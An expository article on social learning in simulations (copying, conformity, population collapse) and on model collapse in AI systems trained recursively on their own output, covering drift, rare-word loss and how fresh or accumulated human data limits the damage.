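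Finding out took one round, the same as copying, so Rogers' reason for copying did not apply, but copying still won. The best strategies used "observe" for nearly all their learning and spent little time learning. They used behaviours they had already learned and went back to learning when payoffs dropped, which usually meant that the environment had changed. The winner, Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's *discountmachine*, also gave less weight to older information and estimated how much a new behaviour would be worth over future rounds.

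Copying worked well because an agent that knows several behaviours generally performs the best of them, so copiers saw behaviours that others had already selected. With payoffs distributed as they were in the tournament, the best of five behaviours has an average payoff 2.3 times that of one picked at random. Even an agent that copied blindly therefore drew from a much better set of behaviours than an innovator did.

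These copiers also got far more feedback from their environment than Rogers' copiers do. Performing a behaviour gave the agent that behaviour's current payoff, so the first use of any copied behaviour tested it. *Cognitive culture* points out that an agent could then switch from a disappointing behaviour to another it knew. Rogers' copiers cannot do this because they have only one behaviour.

Because the strategies innovated so little, much of the exploration came from copying errors. An agent that miscopied acquired a random behaviour that the agent it was watching had not performed. *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011) describes these errors as an important source of new information. Populations that copied more earned more when errors were present, but earned less when errors were removed, with a correlation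 of −0.30 between copying and earnings.

The tournament's winning strategies earned less when they had a population to themselves than when they competed with strategies that innovated more, so the result does not imply that a population should copy as much as possible. *Cognitive culture* treats this as a problem of cooperation, in which innovators supply a public good and copiers use it. Economists have predicted a similar problem among people who can watch each other experiment. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that several experiments found people explored less in groups, although the evidence overall is mixed.

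### Copying the successful and copying the majority

Copying narrowed the range of behaviours the tournament's agents performed, even though they chose whom to watch at random. In the 2011 analysis, populations that copied heavily knew more behaviours collectively and remembered them for longer, but performed fewer, because the agents all settled on the same few good ones. Conformist copying narrows behaviour for a different reason. A conformist's chance of adopting the majority's behaviour is higher than the proportion of the population that performs it, whether or not that behaviour works.

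*Cognitive culture* sets out a standard model of this, in which each individual looks at three others. If p is the share of the population with some behaviour and D is the strength of conformity, the share in the next generation is

p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is negative whenever p is below one half, so a minority behaviour becomes rarer. With D = 0.5, a behaviour that starts at 40% falls to about 3% in ten generations, whereas under random copying it would stay at 40% on average. If individuals instead prefer the behaviour because it is better, the added term is B p(1 − p), which is always positive. With B = 0.3, the behaviour rises from 40% to 94% in ten generations.

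This matters most just after the world has changed, when the right behaviour is new and therefore rare. The tutorial's next chapter, *Model 19*, compares three kinds of critical learner. The random copier copies one individual at random. The conformist looks at three individuals and favours the majority. The payoff-biased copier also looks at three, but takes the right behaviour if any of them has it. If one individual in ten has the right behaviour, the tutorial's rules give a random copier a 10% chance of acquiring it, a payoff-biased copier a 27% chance, and a conformist a 5% chance.

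Payoff-biased copiers therefore dominated the simulation. Random copying did better when the world was stable or finding out was reliable, since looking at three individuals carried a small penalty and gained almost nothing. Conformists won only when the penalty for conformity was small and the penalty for judging payoffs was large. That exception matters because payoffs are often hard to see, as with the potatoes. Early models suggested that selection would favour conformity in most conditions that favour copying at all, on the reasoning that what most people do has usually worked. Later analyses found that conformity holds back good new ideas, particularly in a changing environment. *Cognitive culture* mentions a possible compromise in which only weak conformity does well, because it reinforces useful behaviour that is already common without eliminating it when it is rare.

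The conformists in *Model 19* still find out for themselves when a copy fails, but populations can lose this ability. Whitehead and Richerson (2009), in *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse*, simulated environments with "red noise", in which most of the variation comes in large and infrequent swings. Between swings, the right behaviour hardly changes. Learning for oneself then brings almost no benefit but still lowers fitness, so selection can remove it from the population. When the next large swing comes, nobody is left who can discover what works now, and the population is likely to die out.

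Conformity, heavy penalties for individual learning, and small populations made this loss of individual learning more likely. More variable environments made it less likely, because frequent changes help individual learners persist. Once only copiers remained, the population usually collapsed unless they preferred to copy successful individuals. *Conformists may kill civilizations* (Jones, 2009) mentions the Maya of southern Mexico and the Norse settlers of Greenland as societies that may have failed partly in this way. The simulation shows only that such a failure is possible. It can't be used to choose between this explanation for societal collapse and others, such as overhunting and deforestation.

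Rogers' equilibrium protects against this kind of collapse only if some learners remain and the copiers survive long enough for the learners to spread. A long calm period can remove that protection while everyone appears to be doing well.

Mixing strategies is therefore not enough to make copying good for a population. A strategy helps when it brings in information from the world as it copies, by checking each copy, improving on it, or preferring behaviour that has visibly succeeded. A conformist who consults a hundred neighbours instead of three measures the group's beliefs more exactly, but the result can be just as out of date if none of the hundred has observed the world recently.

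## What repeated copying loses when the world stands still

A population that only copies loses knowledge even if nothing in the world changes, because each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous one produced. In language models, this loss is central to model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides collapse into two stages. Early on, models lose the tails of the original distribution. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Other researchers define collapse differently. The simplest case to analyse is a lineage in which every model after the first learns only from its predecessor's output.

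### How a word disappears

Suppose a corpus of a million words contains "scrimshaw" once. A model learns the word's frequency perfectly, one in a million, and generates a million words for the next model to train on. On average the new corpus contains "scrimshaw" once, but some corpora will contain it two or three times and others not at all. The chance that it is missing is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

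A word with frequency p is missing from a corpus of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. That probability is about 0.14 for a word expected to appear twice and 0.007 for one expected to appear five times.

If "scrimshaw" is missing from the training text, a model that only counts words assigns it a probability of zero, and no later model in the lineage can produce it. If it appears twice, its frequency doubles but can fall again in the next round. Many models assign a little probability to words they have not seen, so a lost word could in principle return, though it rarely would.

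Population geneticists have studied this process since the 1930s as the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation's genes are a random draw from the last generation's. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) made the comparison with language models, and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) showed that the comparison is exact for single words. A word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, so there is no bias against rare words. But through what geneticists call drift, its actual frequency varies randomly, with a variance of p(1 − p)/M per generation, until it reaches zero and stays there.

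How long a word lasts depends mainly on how common it was at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that a word with λ occurrences in the original corpus is still present after k generations with a probability very close to

1 − exp(−λ gₖ)

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is gₖ = 1 − exp(−gₖ₋₁). For a large corpus this gives:

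| Occurrences in the original corpus | Present after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 58% | 9% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 97% | 32% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

The time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to its original count. Suresh and colleagues conclude that relatively frequent words would survive a very large number of rounds. But many words, names and facts appear only a handful of times even in a large corpus, and these may be lost much sooner.

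### Fewer samples for each context

The relevant number for each prediction is how often its context, the text just before it, occurs in the corpus, so the total size of the corpus can be misleading.

The model from earlier completes "The current pope is" with Francis 70% of the time, Leo 20% and Benedict 10%, so two completions drawn at random differ 46% of the time. Seddik, Chen and colleagues proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) that in a lineage of simple next-token models, this figure is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the number of training examples with that context. After ten generations, the average is still above 45% if each corpus contains the phrase a thousand times, but it falls to 16% if each contains it only ten times.

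Every such lineage eventually settles on one completion and never produces another. Seddik and colleagues show that each completion's chance of being the survivor equals its starting probability, whether or not it is correct, so this lineage has a 20% chance of ending up answering only "Leo". The average time until only one completion is left is between roughly n and n² generations, and their simulations suggest it is close to n.

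Phrases are rarer than the words in them, so they disappear sooner. Riis illustrated this with a model that predicts each word from the two before it, starting with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction as the training text. Over ten generations the rarer two-word contexts vanished, so the model had to predict from one previous word, or none, and its prose became more generic. A lineage can therefore keep most of its vocabulary while losing an author's distinctive ways of combining words.

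### The same loss in a bell curve

Drift also affects quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a simple model learns the average and variance of 100 people's heights, generates 100 new heights from a bell curve with those values, and passes them to the next model. A sample's average is calculated from that sample, so the heights are spread slightly less around it than around the true average. If each model divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of heights, n, the expected variance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n every generation. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations (0.99^100).

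The standard correction for this, dividing by n − 1, keeps the expected variance constant, yet Suresh and colleagues show that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every run. This happens because the errors multiply. If a number goes up or down by half at each step with equal probability, its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value. A few runs grow enough to keep the average constant while most decline. In the example with heights, a typical run has lost nearly two thirds of its variance after 100 generations even with the correction, and about 87% without it. The time to collapse grows in proportion to n, so it would be very long for large samples.

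Shumailov and colleagues also proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original data grows without limit, but *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the distance settles at some finite value in almost every run. Each model gets the average height slightly wrong, so the average shifts from one generation to the next, but the shifts get smaller as the variance shrinks, and the average nearly always settles. The expected distance keeps growing only because the average moves very far in a tiny share of runs. Later models therefore usually produce almost identical heights, all somewhat off the original average. *Context Collapse* also finds that the variance survives if the sample grows faster than linearly from one generation to the next.

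### Three sources of error

In these examples the models learn their samples perfectly, so the only error comes from the samples being finite. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and treat it as the main one of three causes of collapse.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution, however much data it is trained on. For example, the heights of a mixed group of adults and toddlers have two peaks. A single bell curve fitted to those heights predicts many people between the peaks, where there are hardly any, and the next model is trained on samples from that curve. If this were the only error, it would occur only in the first generation, because a second bell curve can copy the first exactly.

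Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others or optimise an objective that doesn't quite match the goal. This error would remain even with unlimited data and a model that could represent anything.

These errors can offset or amplify each other. A more flexible model can fit the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit the quirks of a particular sample and pass them on.

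### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a pretrained language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. Then they cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for several generations and ran each experiment five times.

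Later models still learned part of the task, but their performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since the first model had already reached 34. Performance fell only slightly when a random tenth of the original data was kept in each round.

The researchers also used the first model to measure how probable the later models' text was. Over the generations, the first model assigned a high probability to more and more of the text, as one would expect if the tails were disappearing. But the later models also produced more passages that the first model would almost never have written. These were errors that earlier models had introduced and later ones had learned as if they were data. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant passage about Perpendicular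 architecture. The generation 5 model produced a list of languages, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Repetition of this kind is a common fault in text generators, so Shumailov and colleagues checked whether it was causing the collapse. When they penalised repeated phrases during generation, the next models did even worse, with twice the perplexity of the original setup.

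The experiment shows that a lineage can degrade quickly, but it is a poor measure of how much sampling alone contributes to the degradation. Every continuation began from a block of human text, so each generation received some information from outside the loop. But the models generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and so removes rare content much faster than sampling does.

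### Measuring drift in trained models

Le isolated the effect of sampling by comparing trained lineages with pure drift. These tests mainly used a trigram model, which predicts each word mostly from the two before it, based on how often each sequence occurred in its training text. Le started one lineage with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another with the same amount of *Moby-Dick*, then had each model generate the entire training corpus for the next, for 12 generations.

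Le counted as rare any word outside the book's thousand most common. After 12 generations, the Darwin lineage kept 20% of its original rare words and the Melville lineage kept 18%. Le also simulated drift without a language model, by repeatedly drawing 30,000 words at random according to the previous corpus's word counts, and got the same percentage for each lineage. Le did not fit the simulation to these results, since its only inputs were the original word counts and the corpus size. The formula from Suresh and colleagues gives similar chances of survival after 12 generations, 14% for a word that began with one occurrence and 25% for a word that began with two.

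So finite samples account for practically all the vocabulary that the trigram models lost, but not for the garbling of their sentences. By the last generation the Darwin lineage was writing "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept", and its perplexity on Darwin's own text had grown by a factor of 7.7. Drift on single words can't explain this because it doesn't involve word order. The likely cause is that the trigram model chooses some words from only one previous word, or from none, and each generation learns the resulting jumble as if it were Darwin's grammar.

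A small neural network that writes one character at a time lost vocabulary far faster. After six generations it had kept only 4% of its rare words, and it gave each correct character of human text less than a third of the probability that the first generation had. Le found that it misspelled most rare words in the first generation. This imperfect learning added to the sampling error, so a lineage can lose words faster than it would through drift alone.

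OPT-125m gave the opposite result. Le used the same model and Wikipedia collection as Shumailov and colleagues, but sampled at temperature 1 and generated every passage without a prompt, so no human text entered that way. Over ten generations, perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102, but the lineage kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift.

OPT's original pretrained weights were probably reintroducing rare words. Le fine-tuned each generation afresh from those weights, so a model could still use a word that had dropped out of the previous generation's corpus. Le tested this explanation on abstracts of research papers written after OPT's pretraining, in lineages that also received 30% human text. Models that restarted from the pretrained weights levelled off at giving rare words about 38% less probability than a model trained on human text alone. When each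 model instead inherited its predecessor's weights, the shortfall was about 56% and still growing at the end.

Restarting from pretrained weights can only bring back what the model learned in pretraining. In Le's world of fictional people, whose names OPT had never seen, restarting worked worse than inheriting weights. When no facts changed and 30% of the text was fresh, restarted models gave the right city for 19% of people, compared with 65% for models with inherited weights.

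### Chains that converge on the learner's own expectations

Drift is random, so two lineages that start from the same corpus should lose different rare words. But learners also have expectations about what they are learning, and those expectations can push every lineage in the same direction. Researchers who study the evolution of language use the term "iterated learning" for the process in which each person learns a language from the previous person's speech and then speaks to the next, as in the game of telephone.

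A learner that follows Bayes' rule starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing anything, and updates it on what it hears. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that if each learner then picks a language at random according to its updated probabilities, the chain converges to the prior, whatever language it began with (described in Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*).

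A small example shows how. Suppose there are two possible languages. In one, speakers usually say "wringed", and in the other they usually say "wrung", but in both they use the other form a tenth of the time. Every learner gives "wringed" a prior probability of 80% and hears a single word before choosing. If the first speaker uses the "wrung" language, the probability that a learner adopts the "wringed" language is:

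| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing one word | 37% | 57% | 68% | 74% | 77% | 80% |

If each learner hears three words instead of one, the probability is only 41% in the fifth generation, but it still approaches 80%. More data slows the convergence without changing the limit. The first speaker's language has no effect in the long run, because every learner combines the same prior with an imperfect sample, and the chain receives no other information.

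A trigram model has hardly any prior because it mostly reproduces the frequencies in its corpus, which helps explain why plain drift predicted its vocabulary so well. A pretrained language model has a very strong prior, and restoring the same pretrained weights at every generation is like giving every learner in the chain that same prior. The weights that protected OPT's rare words should therefore also pull each generation toward the text the pretrained model was already most likely to produce.

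Guo and colleagues looked for that pull in two larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with about seven billion parameters. They began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text, and each generation wrote 50,000 passages to train the next. They fine-tuned each generation from the same base model and ran the ten-generation experiment five times.

Without any filtering, irregular verbs increasingly took regular forms. On a scale where 1 means that every verb is regular, LLaMA-2's English went from 0.62 to 0.87, and its German and Turkish also became more regular. Rare verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Among the 50 sentence constructions that Guo and colleagues tracked, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on the surrounding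 conversation, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic syntactic ones.

The five runs also became more alike over time, whereas pure drift would have moved them apart. This is good evidence of a shared direction, though it may not all come from the models' expectations. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and discarded the least likely tokens, which suppresses unlikely outputs in the same way in every run. At a temperature of 1, the English verbs still became more regular, but less so, reaching 0.81.

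Guo and colleagues' most distinctive finding concerns compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. For example, "The nurse handed a letter to the pilot" and "The boy sold a bike to his cousin" both describe a transfer from one person to another, and they have the same structure. In LLaMA-2's output, the correlation between similarity of meaning and similarity of structure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The models' accuracy on a separate test of interpreting new sentences rose and fell with it.

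Guo and colleagues explain this with an idea from experiments on human language. A language that people must learn from a few examples tends to become more systematic, because systematic patterns are easier to learn. It stays expressive only if speakers also have to make themselves understood. When a lineage of models trains only on its own output, that output never has to be understood, so simplification continues past the point where it helps and starts to erase distinctions. Consistent with this, compositionality held up when Guo and colleagues kept only passages that did well on comprehension tasks.

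The later decline is clear, but the early rise is less secure evidence for this explanation, because the first generations might have just cleaned up inconsistencies in the original text. To rule that out, Guo and colleagues started another lineage from artificial text that was already completely regular. Its compositionality also rose before falling, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak support for the argument. They also treat a fall in the Zipf exponent, which measures how steeply word frequencies drop from common words to rare ones, as a sign of narrowing. But a lower exponent means a gentler drop, so it cannot show narrowing without a separate count of how many words remain.

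### Skill loss in small populations

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave a related account of how human groups lose skills in an unchanging environment, with Tasmania as his example. Le uses this account as the model for collapse in a fixed world. In it, people try to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, but occasionally someone becomes more skilled, and the next generation copies them instead. The more people try, the more likely at least one is to succeed.

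Suppose copies fall short of the original by two standard deviations on average and follow a bell curve around that average. With ten copiers, the best copy is expected to be about half a standard deviation below the original, so the skill declines a little every generation. With a hundred, the best is expected to be about half a standard deviation above it, so the skill improves. The break-even point is a little under thirty copiers. A group that shrinks below that size starts to lose the skill even if everyone tries as hard as before.

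A larger corpus helps preserve knowledge in a lineage of models, as a larger population does in Henrich's model, because each word is less likely to disappear. But Henrich's copiers can recognise who is best and copy that person, while a model trained on unselected output learns from good and bad passages alike. A larger corpus therefore slows the losses but never produces gains, and the geneticists' drift model fits Le's trigram lineages more closely than Henrich's does. In the drift model, lost variants can return through migration from another population, and fresh data can restore them in a lineage of models.

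## How much human data stops the loss

How much fresh human text a lineage needs depends partly on what happens to old training data. In most lineages described so far, each model's output replaced its predecessor's training text. Under accumulation, each model's output joins the original human text and all earlier output, and the next model trains on everything. Under subsampling, the pool grows the same way, but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of it.

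None of these regimes requires new human text after the start. A lineage that accumulates text does far better than one under replacement, even though the original text makes up only 1% of the pool after 100 generations that each add as much text as the original.

### Why errors add up under replacement

In a simpler version of the heights example, every model is given the true spread of heights and has to learn only the average. The first model estimates the average from the heights of n people, and its estimate misses the true average by a random sampling error, e₁. It then generates n new heights around that estimate.

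Under replacement, the second model sees only those generated heights, and its estimate misses the first model's by a new error, e₂. After G generations the total error is

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_G

These errors are independent and equally large on average, so the expected squared error is G times the first model's.

Under accumulation, the newest heights also miss by e_G, but they make up only 1/G of the pool, so they shift its average by only e_G/G. The total error is

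e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + e_G/G

and the expected squared error is the first model's multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G². However many generations follow, that sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

Subsampling falls in between. Each model's sample differs by chance from the pool, which makes its estimate worse, but this error affects later models only through the heights the model adds to the pool. For averages of large samples, the squared error levels off at π²/2 − 2 (about 2.93) times the first model's.

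| Squared error relative to the first model | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, n heights each time | 10 | 100 | none |
| Replacement, with n more heights each time | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Subsampling | 2.65 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The second row has as much data as accumulation in every generation, but all of it comes from the latest model. Its error grows without limit, though only with the logarithm of G, so accumulation's advantage does not come from quantity alone. Replacement would also keep the error below 1.64 if the model in generation g trained on g² × n heights, but generation 100 would then need 10,000 times the original amount of data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives general conditions on data growth and finds that harder estimation problems need faster growth.

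*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves the π²/6 bound for linear regression, which predicts a quantity from several inputs. With d inputs, n examples per generation and noise of variance v, the first model's expected squared error is v·d/(n − d − 1). Replacement multiplies this error by G, and accumulation multiplies it by the same sum of 1/g² as above. The proof assumes that every generation adds noise of the same variance. If the models also had to estimate that variance, it could shrink over the generations, as the spread of heights did in the previous section.

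Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, provided the samples are large. Accumulation always leaves a model at least as accurate as one trained on about 61% of the original human data. Under replacement, the hundredth model is as accurate as one trained on 1% of that data. They also ran a million simulations of subsampling on a similar problem, estimating the centre of a bell curve from the sample median. The error seemed to level off at a higher value than under accumulation, though they could not tell whether it was still rising slowly.

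### Accumulation in trained models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested replacement and accumulation on small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, training each generation from scratch. The original data were TinyStories, 470 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the original text came from models. Replacement made every model worse at predicting the original kind of story, and the decline was faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. With accumulation, later models did as well as the first or better. When the researchers replaced the data but enlarged each synthetic set to match the size of the accumulated pool, the models still got worse, but more slowly, as the second row of the table shows.

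A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules gave similar results over eight generations. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the error rose mostly in the first generation trained on it, and when synthetic data was added to the earlier data, the error stayed roughly constant.

The results were less reassuring for an image model trained on photographs of faces. Under replacement, the model eventually produced a single kind of face. Under accumulation, its faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but it no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Its error also kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement.

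*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of reusing data in settings that ranged from fitting bell curves to training language models. Test error appeared to stabilise under subsampling, in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool of data. This is relevant to developers with a fixed computing budget, who cannot train on the whole pool as it grows.

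### Why 1% synthetic data can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) also studied linear regression in *Strong Model Collapse*, but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They found that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can stop improving the model.

They analysed a single model trained on a mixture, with a fraction f of fresh data and the rest from a source that gives somewhat wrong answers. Let c² be the average squared difference between that source's answers and the true ones, leaving noise aside. When there are many more examples than inputs, the expected squared error is approximately

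v·d/n + (1 − f)²c²

The first term shrinks as n grows. The second doesn't, because the fitted model settles between the two sources, a fraction 1 − f of the way from the truth to the wrong answers. With 100 inputs and both v and c² equal to 1, their fuller formula gives:

| Training examples | All human | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
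| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

With 1% synthetic data, the error stops falling at about 0.0001, which would be too small to matter for many purposes. "Collapse" here means only that the error stops falling, so a model can collapse and still be very accurate.

Dohmatob and colleagues also call data synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, old newspapers would count as synthetic data for a model tested on today's news. The formula describes the effect of any source with consistent errors, whether a person or a model wrote it.

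Giving synthetic examples less weight leaves some of the error in place, whatever fixed weight is used. In one test with 10,000 human examples and 100 inputs, the best weight for the synthetic data was about zero.

Small neural networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits stopped improving. In language models with 124 million parameters, synthetic stories slowed the gains from extra data, and Dohmatob and colleagues expected a plateau to follow. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

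This result and the π²/6 bound can both hold in the same lineage, because the bound limits how much the error grows but doesn't imply that more data will reduce it. By generation 100, accumulation has given the model 100 times as much data as the first model had, but its squared error is 1.63 times the first model's. If people had produced all that data, the squared error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's.

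The two results also make different assumptions about the synthetic source. Dohmatob and colleagues keep its error, c², fixed while the training set grows, which is closer to the situation of a developer who keeps adding text from the same flawed model. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' lineages, the source is an earlier model, so a larger n in every generation also makes the source more accurate. This is closer to the situation of a developer whose generating models improve.

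Accumulation can also fail outright. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) shows that for any sample size n, there is a family of distributions for which the first model fits well and the second may not. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the first model gives every event a probability within log(n)/n of the true value. For n = 10,000, that margin is less than 0.001. Fitting a second model to the original data plus n synthetic samples then produces collapse with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. The family includes distributions with extremely tall, narrow spikes, and the second model can fit its data better by placing a spike over a synthetic point. Barzilai and Shamir built this family to make accumulation fail, and nothing suggests that language models behave like it. But it shows that keeping the original data is not enough for every kind of model.

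### Adding the same fraction of fresh data each time

Developers can also add some new human data in every generation. In the example with heights, suppose the training set stays the same size and a fraction f of it is fresh. Only 1 − f of the previous model's error then carries over, so the squared error levels off at

1 / (1 − (1 − f)²)

times the first model's. This is about 50 with 1% fresh data, 5.3 with 10%, 2.0 with 30% and 1.3 with 50%. To match accumulation's limit of 1.64, a lineage that discards its old data needs about 37% fresh data in every generation.

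Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, found the same discounting in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. When the errors in each generation are small, the effect of an error made m generations ago is proportional to (1 − f)^(2m), where f is the fraction of fresh data. With 10% fresh data, about 12% of the effect remains after ten generations, and with 50% only about a millionth does. In a simulation of 20 generations, output with 10% fresh data spread further and further from the original clusters, while output with 90% stayed stable. Too little fresh data can therefore make a model's output more scattered in some cases and more uniform in others.

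In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same researchers worked out what such a lineage eventually produces. Diffusion models usually stop just before they have removed all the noise, because the last stretch is numerically unstable. Even a model that has learned perfectly therefore blurs its output slightly, and the next generation blurs it again. If a share f of each generation's training data is fresh, the lineage settles on a mixture in which a share f of the output is original data blurred once, f(1 − f) is blurred twice, and so on. With 30% fresh data, the first two shares are 30% and 21%.

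Blurring removes fine detail first. Suppose the original data have two peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a stopping time of 0.1 in the model's units, the peaks survive five rounds of blurring and merge in the sixth. Output blurred five times or fewer makes up 97% of the final mixture with 50% fresh data, but only 41% with 10%. Even without more human data, the blurring no longer compounds if each generation stops closer to the end than the last and the stopping time approaches zero. This result assumes the models make no other errors.

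Researchers disagree about how small f can be. Fu et al. (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, found that a constant proportion of real data is enough for convergence in transformers that learn from examples in their prompts. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that earlier work underestimated how much human data lineages need because it measured error as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities.

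Straight-line distance is misleading when there are many possible outputs. For example, two models could choose among 50,000 words, with one using only the first half of the list and the other only the second half, and each picking the words in its half with equal probability. They never produce the same word, yet the distance between them is only about 0.009, and it would be smaller with a longer list. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao distance, which puts these models as far apart as possible whatever the length of the list.

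The criticism of the older measure is convincing, but the theorem's human data requirement is hard to take literally. At temperature 1, if the rarest word has a probability of one in a million, the theorem guarantees stability only above a ratio of more than two trillion human tokens to every synthetic one. It doesn't show that a lineage below that ratio must collapse.

### Fresh text and rare words

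Le's lineages stabilised with far less. Le repeated the trigram experiments on Darwin and Melville with fresh sentences from the same books in every generation, and also with accumulation. The table shows the results for Darwin after 12 generations, along with OPT-125m's results on Wikipedia text after ten:

| Fresh text in each generation | Darwin: rare words kept | Fresh text alone | Darwin: perplexity multiplied by | OPT-125m: rare words kept |
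|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | 7.7 | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 15% | 2.8 | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 40% | 1.6 | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% | 1.3 | 89% |
| None, with accumulation | 100% | – | 1.3 | not tested |

For rare words, the results for *Moby-Dick* were within two percentage points of those for Darwin. Drift with fresh text added predicted the trigram models' results with an error of less than one percentage point after 12 generations.

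The "fresh text alone" column shows how many of the original rare words the fresh sentences would supply by themselves. A tenth of the text supplies 15% of them, because a short passage contains more different words for its length than a long one. The synthetic text supplies the rest. If φ is the share that fresh text supplies and σ is copying fidelity, the share of rare words kept levels off at

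φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ)

The figures for Darwin imply that σ is roughly 0.8, so copying preserves most rare words in any one round, and fresh text only has to replace the ones that were lost.

Keeping text matters as much as adding new human text. Over 12 generations, the lineage with 10% fresh text received 36,000 tokens of new human writing, more than the 30,000 it started with, but still lost half of its rare words because it discarded each batch after one use. The accumulating lineage lost none, even though it received no new human text.

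That score is perfect partly because Le counted words in the training corpus, and an accumulated corpus always contains the original book. The model trained on that corpus still predicted Darwin's writing less well than the first model did, with 1.3 times the perplexity.

### What counts as collapse

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight. Three concern error, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all or rise without limit. Four concern the output, which may lose variance, lose its tails, lose or merge distinct groups, or include things that could never occur in the original data. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

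Researchers who define collapse differently have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In a 2023 experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues found that an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the most alarming results depend on replacing old data with each new generation's output. They point out that developers keep their old data after training a model, and that training sets have been growing. The training set for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion over three versions. The researchers conclude that error is unlikely to rise catastrophically or without limit.

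Their objection to replacement is sound, but one of their supporting arguments is weaker. They calculate that even under replacement, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, because there may be a quadrillion tokens of text. But they treat the corpus as one large sample, and a context that occurs only ten times can be left with a single completion after about ten generations.

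Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect real tail data to be lost, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly. Average error can hide such losses. If a model's average loss per token rises from 3 to 6 on the rarest 1% of text and stays at 3 on the rest, the overall average is still only 3.03. The image model that stopped drawing glasses lost that detail under accumulation.

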